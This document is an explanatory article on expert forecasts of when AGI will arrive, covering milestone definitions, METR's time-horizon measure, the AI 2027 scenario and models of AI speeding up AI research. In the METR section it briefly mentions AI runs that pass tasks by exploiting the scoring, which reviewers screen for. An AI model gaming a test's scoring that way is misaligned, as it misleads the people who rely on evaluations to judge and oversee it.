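# Expert forecasts of when artificial general intelligence will arrive

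## What does a forecast date for AGI refer to?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches people across most or all cognitive work. There is no agreed test for when it has arrived, and forecasters use different thresholds. Their forecasts come from surveys of AI researchers, prediction markets and forecasting sites, research groups that extrapolate trends in AI abilities, and the heads of the companies that build the leading systems. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed the field for the policy research organisation RAND in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, and found that forecast dates have moved from around mid-century towards the near term over the past five years.

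Two recent forecasts appear to conflict. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive during 2027. They belong to the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. Two months earlier, AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, had published its latest survey. The survey's 50% date for "high-level machine intelligence" was 2042, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio.

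Much of that fifteen-year gap comes from the forecasts using different milestones. The earlier date is for AI that can do AI research well enough that a company would rely on it alone for that work. The later date is for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, including bricklaying and surgery, so one person could hold both views. Some disagreement remains, though. AI Impacts' respondents answered in December 2024, almost two years before the other forecast, and Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. That is hard to reconcile with 2042 unless physical work takes well over a decade longer to automate.

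### The milestones

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on AI Impacts' first survey, says high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is achieved "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better ...". A robot that lays bricks perfectly but costs ten times a bricklayer's wage would not meet this definition. AI Impacts also asks about full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which machines could take over every occupation entirely. The 2,778 researchers whom Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2024) surveyed for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* put FAOL decades after HLMI, even though the two definitions sound similar.

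Even the label HLMI can change meaning within a single text. Sarma and colleagues, in a text that language models mostly drafted, use it in their summary for machines that beat people at every task, but in a later chapter for AI that could do most jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. The second, much lower standard comes from an older survey by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom.

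The AI Futures Project forecasts a series of milestones. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes the first, the Automated Coder (AC), as an AI so useful for coding that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than give it up. With a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), a company would rather rely on the AI alone for research than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Because both definitions depend on what a company would choose, an AI could meet them while still doing some things worse than a person, if its speed and number of copies made up for it. The group uses AGI to mean Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) defines superintelligence, a milestone beyond TED-AI, as AI much better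 than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Company leaders tend to use looser definitions. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". As Sarma and colleagues point out, that leaves open which tasks qualify and how many count as "most". Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, uses "minimal AGI" to mean an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI", which his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes as "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields" and able to work alone for days or weeks on tasks a person could do at a computer. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* starts from that essay and tries to make the company's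 prediction precise enough for events to prove it false.

| Milestone | Work it covers | Bar to clear | Physical work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI (AI Impacts) | Every task | Better and cheaper than human workers | Yes |
| FAOL (AI Impacts) | Every occupation | Full automation is possible | Yes |
| Automated Coder | Coding | Company would give up its human engineers first | No |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | AI research | Preferred to the best human researchers without AI | No |
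| TED-AI | Virtually all cognitive tasks | At least equal to top experts | No |
| Minimal AGI (Legg) | Ordinary human cognitive tasks | What people can typically do | No |
| Powerful AI (Amodei) | Most intellectual fields | Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner | Only through a computer |
| AGI (OpenAI's charter) | Most economically valuable work | Better than humans, with high autonomy | Unclear |

Forecasters cannot measure progress towards these milestones directly, so they track quantities that they can measure. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a *time horizon*, which is the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Length here means the time a skilled person would need, so an AI with an eight-hour horizon may finish an eight-hour task in minutes. The measure also depends on the tasks in the test, and *The Most Important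 Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that real work is messier and that AI copes with much shorter stretches of it.

A *capabilities index* combines many benchmarks into one score. The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and Anthropic has its own version, the AECI. *Uplift* is the factor by which AI help speeds up a group's work, so at 2x, a year's work takes six months. The factor can vary widely depending on whose work, or what, it describes. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports two figures from METR's November 2026 investigation of Anthropic. Staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. The company's AECI scores were rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate.

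Forecasters disagree even when they are dating the same exactly measured event. For its spring 2026 survey, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI would reach an eight-hour time horizon at 80% success. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster (a person with a proven record of accurate forecasts) said 2028, and the median member of the public said 2037.

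### Ability, deployment and economic change

A date can also mark different moments in the life of one technology. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages:

- *Capability existence*: a system with the ability exists for the first time, probably inside the company that built it.
- *Operational deployment*: people use that ability in widely available products or in their ordinary work.
- *Societal transformation*: the technology begins to have a measurable, large-scale effect on productivity, jobs, national security or the balance of power between states.

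Computer scientists mostly forecast the first stage, while economists mostly forecast the last. In Sarma and colleagues' example, a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

There is already a gap between the first two stages. The Indian Express reported that the models behind the faster progress that METR found at Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026, and that the company was using them internally but had not released them. Outsiders may therefore not learn that a milestone has been reached until some time later, or may argue for months over whether it has.

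The length of the later gap is harder to judge. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Software spreads faster than motors and wiring. ChatGPT, for example, had 100 million users within two months of its launch. Sarma and colleagues add that a capable enough AI might help deploy itself, and they advise against assuming that the old delays will hold.

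Most of the milestones in the table, including FAOL, belong to the first stage. Sarma and colleagues write that FAOL requires economic deployment as well as capability, but Grace and colleagues define it as all occupations becoming "fully automatable", which concerns what machines could do, not what employers have done with them. "Transformative AI", a term from the philanthropic adviser Holden Karnofsky, belongs to the third stage. It means AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, which some modellers translate into a tenfold acceleration of economic growth.

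Ordinary people's forecasts also depend on which AI capability they are asked about. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared US adults with staff at Anthropic, which published the study. Among US adults, 39% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, but only 5% of US workers expected it to be able to do at least 80% of their own current job by then. Among Anthropic staff, the figures were 91% and over half. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected more unemployment, and the strength of that link was very similar. This suggests that the groups disagree mainly about what AI will be able to do, and less about how that would affect unemployment.

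### How to read a distribution

A single published year usually summarizes a spread of probability over many years, which forecasters call a *timeline*. AI Impacts' respondents, for instance, each give three pairs of year and probability for a milestone. Analysts fit a continuous curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that both steps involve judgement calls. The resulting cumulative curve gives, for each year, the probability that the milestone has arrived by then.

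An invented example shows how much a one-year summary leaves out. Suppose a forecaster believes the following about some milestone:

| Period | Chance that it arrives in this period | Chance that it has arrived by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 18% | 18% |
| 2028 | 14% | 32% |
| 2029 | 12% | 44% |
| 2030 | 10% | 54% |
| 2031–2035 | 22% | 76% |
| 2036–2045 | 14% | 90% |
| 2046–2065 | 10% | 100% |

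The *mode*, the most likely year, is 2027. The *median*, the date by which AGI has a 50% chance of having arrived, falls in 2030. The *mean*, or probability-weighted average, is about 2034 if the probability is spread evenly within each period. A small chance of a very late date makes the mean much later. If the forecaster gave even a 1% chance that AGI never arrives, the mean would have no finite value, but the median would hardly change.

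A newspaper could report this forecast under the headline "Expert predicts AGI in 2027", although the forecaster thinks there is an 82% chance that AGI will not arrive that year. Another could use "AGI unlikely before 2030", which is accurate, since the chance of arrival by the end of 2029 is 44%. Real data can be reported just as selectively. Respondents to the survey by Grace and colleagues gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, so an editor could write an alarming story using the first number or a calming one using the second.

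*AI 2027* is the best-known real case. Many readers took the year in its title for the authors' central estimate. By the time the scenario appeared in April 2025, its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his median from 2027 to 2028, though 2027 was still his mode. Other team members had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of those members, suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

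A writer who builds a scenario by repeatedly asking what will most likely happen next, and adds up the times, gets a total that is too short, as a commenter pointed out in the online discussion *It looks like AI 2027 was posted on April 3rd, 2025?*. This happens because delays can lengthen a project by more than good luck can shorten it. For example, if each of ten consecutive steps has a 60% chance of taking two months and a 40% chance of taking eight, the most likely length of each step is two months, and the writer's total is 20 months. But the chance that all ten steps take two months is only 0.6%, and the most likely total is 44 months, with four slow steps.

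One outcome can rarely show that a distribution was wrong. If the milestone in the invented example arrived in 2040, the forecaster could fairly point out that the table showed a 24% chance of a date after 2035. Over many questions, observers can test a forecaster's *calibration*, meaning whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Forecasts of AGI itself can't be tested this way yet, and Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

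### Forecasts that carry a condition

Many published dates depend on assumptions about other events. For example, the survey estimates in AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) assume that human scientific activity continues "without major negative disruption". A war that destroyed chip factories would presumably violate that assumption. It is less clear from the wording whether an agreed pause in AI development would.

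The AI Futures Project used to be vague about whether its forecasts allowed for slowdowns with non-technical causes. Its supplementary materials implied that they did, while some of its members explicitly assumed that no such slowdowns would happen. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues decided that from then on they would forecast what happens if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Their November statement that a Superhuman AI Researcher is likely in 2027 has a similar condition, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown".

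To turn a forecast that assumes no slowdown into a prediction of what will happen, a reader has to supply the chance of a slowdown. Suppose a milestone has a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 at full speed, there is a 25% chance of a deliberate slowdown, and any slowdown would push the milestone past 2027. The overall chance is then 0.75 × 0.60, or 45%, so the milestone is less likely than not to arrive by then, even though no one's view of the technology has changed. Two forecasters who move their dates later are also reporting different things if one is responding to new limits on AI development and the other to disappointing progress.

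The size of that adjustment is still unsettled. In 2026 Amodei publicly called on all the leading laboratories to slow down voluntarily. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed.

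## How do trends in AI abilities lead to a date such as 2027?

Most arguments for a date as near as 2027 extend a single trend, the roughly exponential growth since 2019 in the length of software task that the best AI can complete. Forecasters project that growth to the point where they think AI could take over all the coding at an AI company. They then add some time, often only months, for automated coding to lead to automated research and then to AGI. Well-informed people disagree about how to measure ability, how fast it will grow and what level is enough, and their disagreements move the date by several years.

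### What drives the growth

AI companies improve their models partly by training them with more computing power and partly by finding methods that use it more efficiently. Forecasters multiply the amount of computing power by the gain in efficiency and call the result *effective compute*. Suppose that each year a company uses four times as much computing power, and better algorithms cut the amount needed for a given result to a third. Its effective compute then grows twelvefold a year.

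Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project says in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that his group plots ability against effective compute rather than calendar time. If AGI has not arrived within a few years, he expects the inputs to grow more slowly, because investment, chip production and research staff cannot keep multiplying at their present rate. This slowdown matters a good deal for later dates. If the time horizon in the invented example doubles every four months, and growth in effective compute then falls from twelvefold to threefold a year, the same relationship gives a doubling only every nine months. AI that speeds up its own development would tend to shorten the doubling time.

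Benchmark scores have risen steadily along with these inputs. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025), in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, reported that during 2025 leading systems rose from about 5% to about 25% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from over 100 fields. On FrontierMath, whose problems take experts hours or days, they rose from about 10% to about 25%. Most of this improvement came without larger training runs, so better methods must account for much of it. By November 2026, Anthropic had reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

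Percentage scores are a poor basis for a long forecast, though, because they cannot go above 100 and AI now gets close to that within a year or two of a test's release. Lifland recalls that in 2024 his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo could not think of a benchmark that would still be hard for AI after 2027, or perhaps even 2026. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR avoided this problem by putting easy and hard tests on one scale, the time people need to complete them.

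### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the method in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. The paper's reasoning is that AI agents often have the knowledge for each step of a job but struggle to string many steps together, and that the time a task takes a human expert strongly predicts whether an AI will complete it.

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR tests AIs on tasks that come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained, and a computer can score the result. The tasks take a person anywhere from about a second to many hours. To measure a task's length, METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do it as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. Where it has no reliable human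 times, it uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks. An AI then attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it passed by exploiting the scoring.

METR next fits a curve that gives the AI's chance of success for each task length. In its standard form, the chance is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the length at which the AI succeeds half the time, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is h. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the same curve passes through 80%.

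METR added Claude Mythos Preview, for example, to its chart in May 2026. Marcus reports in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the model's 50% horizon was about 16 hours, and Naam puts its 80% horizon at 4 hours in *The Real World vs the Graphs*. Together these imply a b of 1. The curve then gives a 94% chance of success on a one-hour task, 67% on an eight-hour task and 20% on a 64-hour task. The chance reaches 99% only for tasks of under ten minutes. Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI progress, objects that a measure with a 50% pass mark cannot address reliability, which he considers the main weakness of these systems. METR answers that measuring a 99% horizon properly would take many more very short tasks, and that a few faulty ones could spoil the result. It expects horizons at higher thresholds to follow a similar trend, since the 50% and 80% horizons have done so.

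An AI's chance of success varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that it has an even chance on each two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved around a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. To measure how long tasks take, METR times paid workers who come to each task without background, as a new hire or a freelancer would. An experienced employee who already knew the project would usually be quicker.

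The tidiness of the tasks has drawn the most criticism. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that few of the tasks penalize mistakes or require careful use of a limited resource, and none involve other people or AIs. METR itself acknowledges these differences from ordinary work. Witkin also considers the group of human testers too small and unrepresentative to support the numbers. METR has also found evidence that automatic tests overstate the usefulness of AI's work. According to a March 2026 finding in METR's *Notes*, maintainers of real software projects would have rejected roughly half of the fixes written by AI agents that passed the tests.

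### The latest figures

METR first estimated that the horizon doubled about every seven months, based on models from 2019 to early 2025. Growth since 2024 has been faster. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, it estimated a doubling time since 2024 of 89 days, compared with 109 days on the old set. METR thinks this is probably because the new tasks have a slightly different spread of difficulty. Over nine doublings, the 20-day difference adds up to six months.

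The current horizon is harder to estimate than the growth rate. METR warns that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and the best models reached that level in the spring. The uncertainty was large even before then. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a range from 5 to 66 hours. At four months per doubling, that range spans 15 months of progress. One reason for the uncertainty is a shortage of long tasks. *How to game the METR plot* counted just six tasks between two and four hours long in the original set. Most of them were cybersecurity contests, so a company could have raised its model's score by training on such contests.

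METR's latest statement came out on 20 November. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned that the abilities that matter for AI research are also becoming harder to measure. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes continued exponential improvement in some abilities and weaker results on tasks that call for judgement. For example, when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. The newest models' designs were still rated "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Matt Putz of METR expects that trends on this kind of work will remain hard to establish.

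Because METR's tasks are running out, some forecasters infer the horizon from a capabilities index. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points on Epoch AI's index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. Epoch AI has estimated progress at 14 points a year since late 2024. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that OpenAI's internal version of the index shows 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Those rates imply doublings about every 4.3 and 3.7 months, respectively. They agree well with METR's direct measurements, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the five-point rule comes from models that METR had already measured. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's index in a similar way to estimate that the most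 powerful available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours.

Two recent reanalyses tested how far the trend depends on METR's statistical choices. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for failed human attempts and for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were less certain, since an error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At four months per doubling, that would shift the forecast date of AGI by only about five months. It would be more serious if METR used more skilled people on its harder tasks, because that would distort the growth rate, but ErnestScribbler had no data to test this.

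Using 26 AIs and 228 tasks, Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that some doublings are harder than others. For an AI, tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult than tasks that take two minutes, so a jump from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside the range of 2 to 30 minutes, difficulty rises with the logarithm of human time, much as METR assumes. The best systems' 50% horizon was already about 40 minutes in January 2025, so the easier range probably explains little of the growth since then.

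### From the trend to a date

The forecast date depends on the forecaster's choices. For example, if the 80% horizon was 4 hours in March 2026, roughly where Naam puts Claude Mythos Preview, and AI can automate coding once it handles tasks of one work-year (2,000 hours), then the horizon has to grow 500-fold, or about nine doublings. That takes 36 months at four months per doubling, or 63 months at METR's original rate of seven months.

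Some forecasters expect each doubling to take less time than the one before. If the first takes D months and each later one takes a fraction r of the time before it, then n doublings take

D × (1 − r^n) / (1 − r)

months. With D at four months and r at 0.9, so that each doubling is 10% shorter than the last, nine doublings take about 25 months. The table repeats the calculation for other targets.

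| Target for the 80% horizon | Doublings needed | Every 4 months | Every 7 months | 4 months at first, then each 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month (167 hours) | 5.4 | 22 months (around the end of 2027) | 38 months (spring 2029) | 17 months (summer 2027) |
| One work-year (2,000 hours) | 9.0 | 36 months (early 2029) | 63 months (mid-2031) | 25 months (spring 2028) |
| Three work-years (6,000 hours) | 10.6 | 42 months (autumn 2029) | 74 months (spring 2032) | 27 months (mid-2028) |

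The same starting point therefore gives dates from 2027 to 2032, and only the lowest target gives 2027. With METR's faster doubling time of 89 days, a work-year target is reached in spring 2028 if that doubling time stays constant, and in late summer 2027 only if each doubling is 10% shorter than the last. AI companies' internal models are usually ahead of the public models that METR tests, which makes every date earlier by the length of that lead.

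Nobody has a good way to choose the target. A human software engineer does not work on one indivisible task for a year, so it isn't obvious that an AI would need to. But the tasks in METR's set are simpler and better defined than real work, which is a reason to require a long horizon on them before concluding that AI can do the job. When IEEE Spectrum asked Megan Kinniment of METR what AI could do with a horizon of 167 hours at 50% reliability, she pointed to speeding up AI research. She also stressed that METR's dates only extrapolate results on its own tasks and leave out real-world factors and changes in the growth of computing power.

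The AI Futures Project has changed its own inputs a lot. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thinks an Automated Coder needs from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. In the constant-rate calculation above, his old inputs give 58 months and his new ones give 36. Lowering the required horizon accounts for six to nine months of the 22-month difference, depending on which input one changes first, and it came from his judgement of one model rather than from the trend.

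Forecasters can reach quite different results even with closely related models. In February 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR simplified the AI Futures Project's model to eight parameters and estimated that 99% of AI research and development would be automated by around 2032. This milestone is more demanding than automated coding, but the AI Futures Project would expect it to follow fairly quickly.

### *AI 2027* and the shrinking doublings

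*AI 2027* is the best-known use of this method. In Astral Codex Ten's summary of the scenario, coding agents become good enough in 2027 to speed up AI research substantially, and superintelligence follows by early 2028. A supplement extrapolated METR's trend to the horizon needed for a superhuman coder, adjusting for how far internal models are ahead of public ones and for AI's contribution to research. It then estimated the time from that coder to AGI.

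The year in the title predates that calculation. Lifland told AXRP that 2027 was near Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing in 2024, before METR had published its measure. Kokotajlo thought then that AI was already good at most things apart from long tasks, and that a few more orders of magnitude of training aimed at long tasks might be enough. The later forecasts served mainly to explain the team's reasoning, because moving the whole story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work. METR's trend did make 2027 look plausible to the team.

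The supplement gave a 45% chance to exponential growth in the horizon, 45% to faster-than-exponential growth and 10% to slower growth. Faster-than-exponential growth matters most for a date in 2027, and Lifland gives two reasons to expect it. He expects AI will eventually be better than the best humans at tasks of every length, which would make its horizon infinite, and exponential growth never reaches infinity. He also thinks long tasks share most of their skills, such as planning, noticing errors and changing course. An AI that can do a 100-year task would need to learn little more to do a 500-year task, whereas going from one minute to five requires many separate new skills.

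The result depends heavily on when the speed-up begins and how strong it is, and neither reason is enough to determine these. In the work-year example, the doublings take 35 months in total if each is 1% shorter than the one before, hardly less than at a constant rate. They take 30 months if each is 5% shorter, and 20 months if each is 15% shorter.

In June 2025, a physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the model, much of it about this curve. Titotal argued that there was little evidence for the assumed acceleration, that the curve fitted METR's past data badly, and that it led to an early date almost regardless of how capable AI was at the start. The formula above supports the last point. If each doubling is 10% shorter than the one before, even infinitely many doublings take only ten times as long as the first. With a first doubling of four months, the horizon becomes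 infinite after 40 months, whatever its present length. If the AI of March 2026 had managed only one-second tasks instead of four-hour ones, it would have reached a work-year about four and a half years later at a constant doubling rate. With shrinking doublings, the delay would be only one year.

Lifland accepted some of titotal's criticisms and revised the model, but he kept the assumption of faster-than-exponential growth. In the group's newer model he gives that assumption a 90% probability, with a wide range for the strength of the speed-up. To set that strength, he wrote down how hard various jumps in task length seemed to him, without looking at what his answers implied for the date, and then fitted the curve to them. He gives past data some weight, but not much, because he expects an eventual speed-up regardless of the trend so far. He told AXRP that the shape of the curve and the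 level needed for automated coding are the two biggest limitations of the approach.

This is a fair defence against the charge of bad curve-fitting, because Lifland does not claim to have derived the curve from the data. It also means that a date in 2027 depends more on his and his colleagues' intuitions about long tasks than a graph of METR's results would suggest. Extending the trend alone, at the faster recent rate, to tasks that take a person a year of work gives 2028 or 2029.

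### Real research tasks at OpenAI and Google

In November 2026 Naam, a technology writer, quantified the objection that real work is messier than benchmarks. Using data released by Google and OpenAI, he calculated that AI can complete real research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and an adjusted 16 minutes at OpenAI with 80% success. The capabilities index implies horizons 41 and 33 times as long, or roughly six to nine hours. *AI 2027*'s chart, which showed AI completing tasks of several months by then, was too high by a factor of more than 100.

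The OpenAI figure can be roughly checked against data that OpenAI began publishing in September in *Research acceleration* (2026). An AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded at the tasks that researchers gave them, and the tasks were grouped by how long a person would have needed. The November update reported that between March and October success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The table adds the horizons found by fitting METR's kind of curve to each month's two success rates, treating every task in a group as if its length were the group's logarithmic midpoint.

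| OpenAI research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% | |
| Fitted 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| Fitted 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 80% horizon for October matches Naam's partly by luck. He had data on shorter tasks, and he raised the success rates to allow for faulty tools and for requests that were ambiguous or impossible. Two groups of long tasks are weak evidence of success rates on short ones. Still, OpenAI's published numbers clearly fit an 80% horizon of minutes rather than hours. Google's nine-minute figure comes from Naam's reading of a chart released with the Gemini 4 Argon model. The chart covered a single period, so it cannot show whether Google's figure is growing.

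Other evidence supports this. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two at the top of its index, met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee. In its September report, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also said that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention.

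Part of the gap comes from different ways of measuring task length. METR times people who are new to a task, and by one estimate that Naam mentions, an expert in the particular field could be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's task lengths are closer to expert time, a tenfold correction would reduce Naam's 33-fold gap to about threefold. Naam accepts that *AI 2027* recognizes this problem, which is also one reason for setting a target as long as a work-year. A forecaster who keeps that target and then subtracts the whole gap would therefore count some of it twice.

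Naam also anticipates the reply that exponential growth soon makes up for a gap of constant size. A 33-fold gap is five doublings, so at four months per doubling it delays the date by 20 months, and even a 100-fold gap is only about seven doublings. Such a delay would rule out 2027 but leave the early 2030s quite possible. A widening gap would be much worse for the method, because growth on the benchmark would no longer indicate growth in useful ability. For example, going from 16 minutes to a 40-hour week takes a little over seven doublings, which is about two and a half years at four months each but more than eleven years at the 19 months in the table.

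Naam believes that the gap is widening. The OpenAI figures support him at 80% success but mostly not at 50%, where a doubling every five months is only a little slower than METR's recent trend. Agents at OpenAI have become much better at long tasks but not much more reliable on short ones.

That pattern can be read in at least two ways. One is that some failures have nothing to do with task length. If a fifth of all requests were impossible, even a perfect AI could not get above 80% on the shortest tasks, and its 80% horizon would stay near zero however capable it became. Naam's adjustment is meant to deal with this, and he says the remaining uncertainty does not change his conclusions much. Success also varies widely with the type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users, and mixing such different jobs flattens the curve. The other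 reading is Lifland's. He expects the curve to flatten as AI gets better at long tasks, and would see that as an early sign of faster-than-exponential growth. When he spoke to AXRP, he thought METR's results did not yet show this flattening.

Seven months of data from one company are not enough to show which of these readings is right, partly because the tasks keep changing. OpenAI warns that some of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers choose to delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). If researchers have learned which jobs suit the agents, the figures overstate progress, but if they now delegate harder jobs of the same length, the 80% horizon may have grown faster than it appears.

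## How much sooner could AGI come if AI speeds up AI research?

A forecast that extends a trend at a constant rate assumes that AI companies will keep improving their models about as fast as they do now. Progress may speed up, because the companies already use AI to write code, run experiments and analyse the results. Faster research produces better models sooner, and those models can then speed up research even more. Researchers call this feedback loop *recursive self-improvement*, although The Indian Express uses the term only for AI that designs and builds its successor without human help.

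Until November 2026, most public evidence of how much AI speeds up AI research came from staff at AI companies estimating their own productivity. METR then published an assessment that drew on Anthropic's internal data. METR found that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and guessed that AI had caused most of the increase. If that guess is right and the same is true across the field, a milestone that looked five years away at the old pace would arrive in less than three, or sooner if the speedup keeps growing.

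### From faster researchers to faster progress

If AI doubles what each researcher can do, the pace of progress less than doubles, because research also needs computing power for experiments. Suppose a project takes ten days: researchers think and code for four, then wait six for an experiment to run. If AI makes the researchers ten times as fast, the project still takes 6.4 days, so progress is only about 1.6 times as fast. Even if their work took no time at all, progress would be only about 1.7 times as fast.

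Real companies have more room to adapt. Researchers with time to spare can design experiments more carefully, try ideas on a small scale first and stop a failing run early. AI could also improve *research taste*, the ability to choose which experiments are worth running, and so get more out of the same chips. Extra labour therefore keeps helping, but with diminishing returns.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* starts from the productivity gain of about 4x given in Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview. Taken literally, this means that AI helps Anthropic as much as if its technical staff could do four hours of work in every hour. Doubling the pace of progress takes about five times as much labour by Redwood Research's estimate, and about eight times as much in the AI Futures Project's model. The table assumes that the pace of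 progress rises as a fixed power of labour, and sets that power to match each estimate (0.43 and 0.33).

| Staff productivity | Pace of progress, if 5x labour doubles it | Pace of progress, if 8x labour doubles it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7x | 1.3x | 1.2x |
| 2x | 1.3x | 1.3x |
| 4x | 1.8x | 1.6x |
| 12x | 2.9x | 2.3x |

A 1.7x speedup of overall progress is therefore a much stronger claim than a 1.7x gain in staff productivity. On these assumptions, the speedup would require staff to be 3.4 to 4.9 times as productive.

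A speedup can also fade, because improvements tend to get harder to find and each new generation of AI may need more research than the last. If each generation needs 1.3 times as much research but makes research only 1.2 times as fast, it takes about 8% longer to build than the one before. If it instead makes research 1.5 times as fast, each generation takes about 13% less time, and the acceleration sustains itself. Forecasters call this a *software-only singularity* when it happens without growth in the supply of chips. Nobody has measured the two rates well enough to say which case applies. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham of METR discussed a new economic model of this question in July 2026.

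### The uplift model of August 2026

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project began to forecast the Automated Coder mainly from *coding uplift*, meaning the uplift of software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1x means that AI makes no difference, so the group tracks the amount above 1. In the simplest version of the model, (uplift − 1) doubles at a constant rate, and the time until the milestone is

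D × log₂((A − 1) / (U − 1))

where U is the uplift today, A is the uplift at which AI counts as an Automated Coder, and D is the doubling time.

Daniel Kokotajlo's median inputs were an uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months and a target of 20x. The part of the uplift above 1x then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.2, doublings. At five months each, these take about 21 months, so starting from August 2026, the uplift reaches the target in spring 2028.

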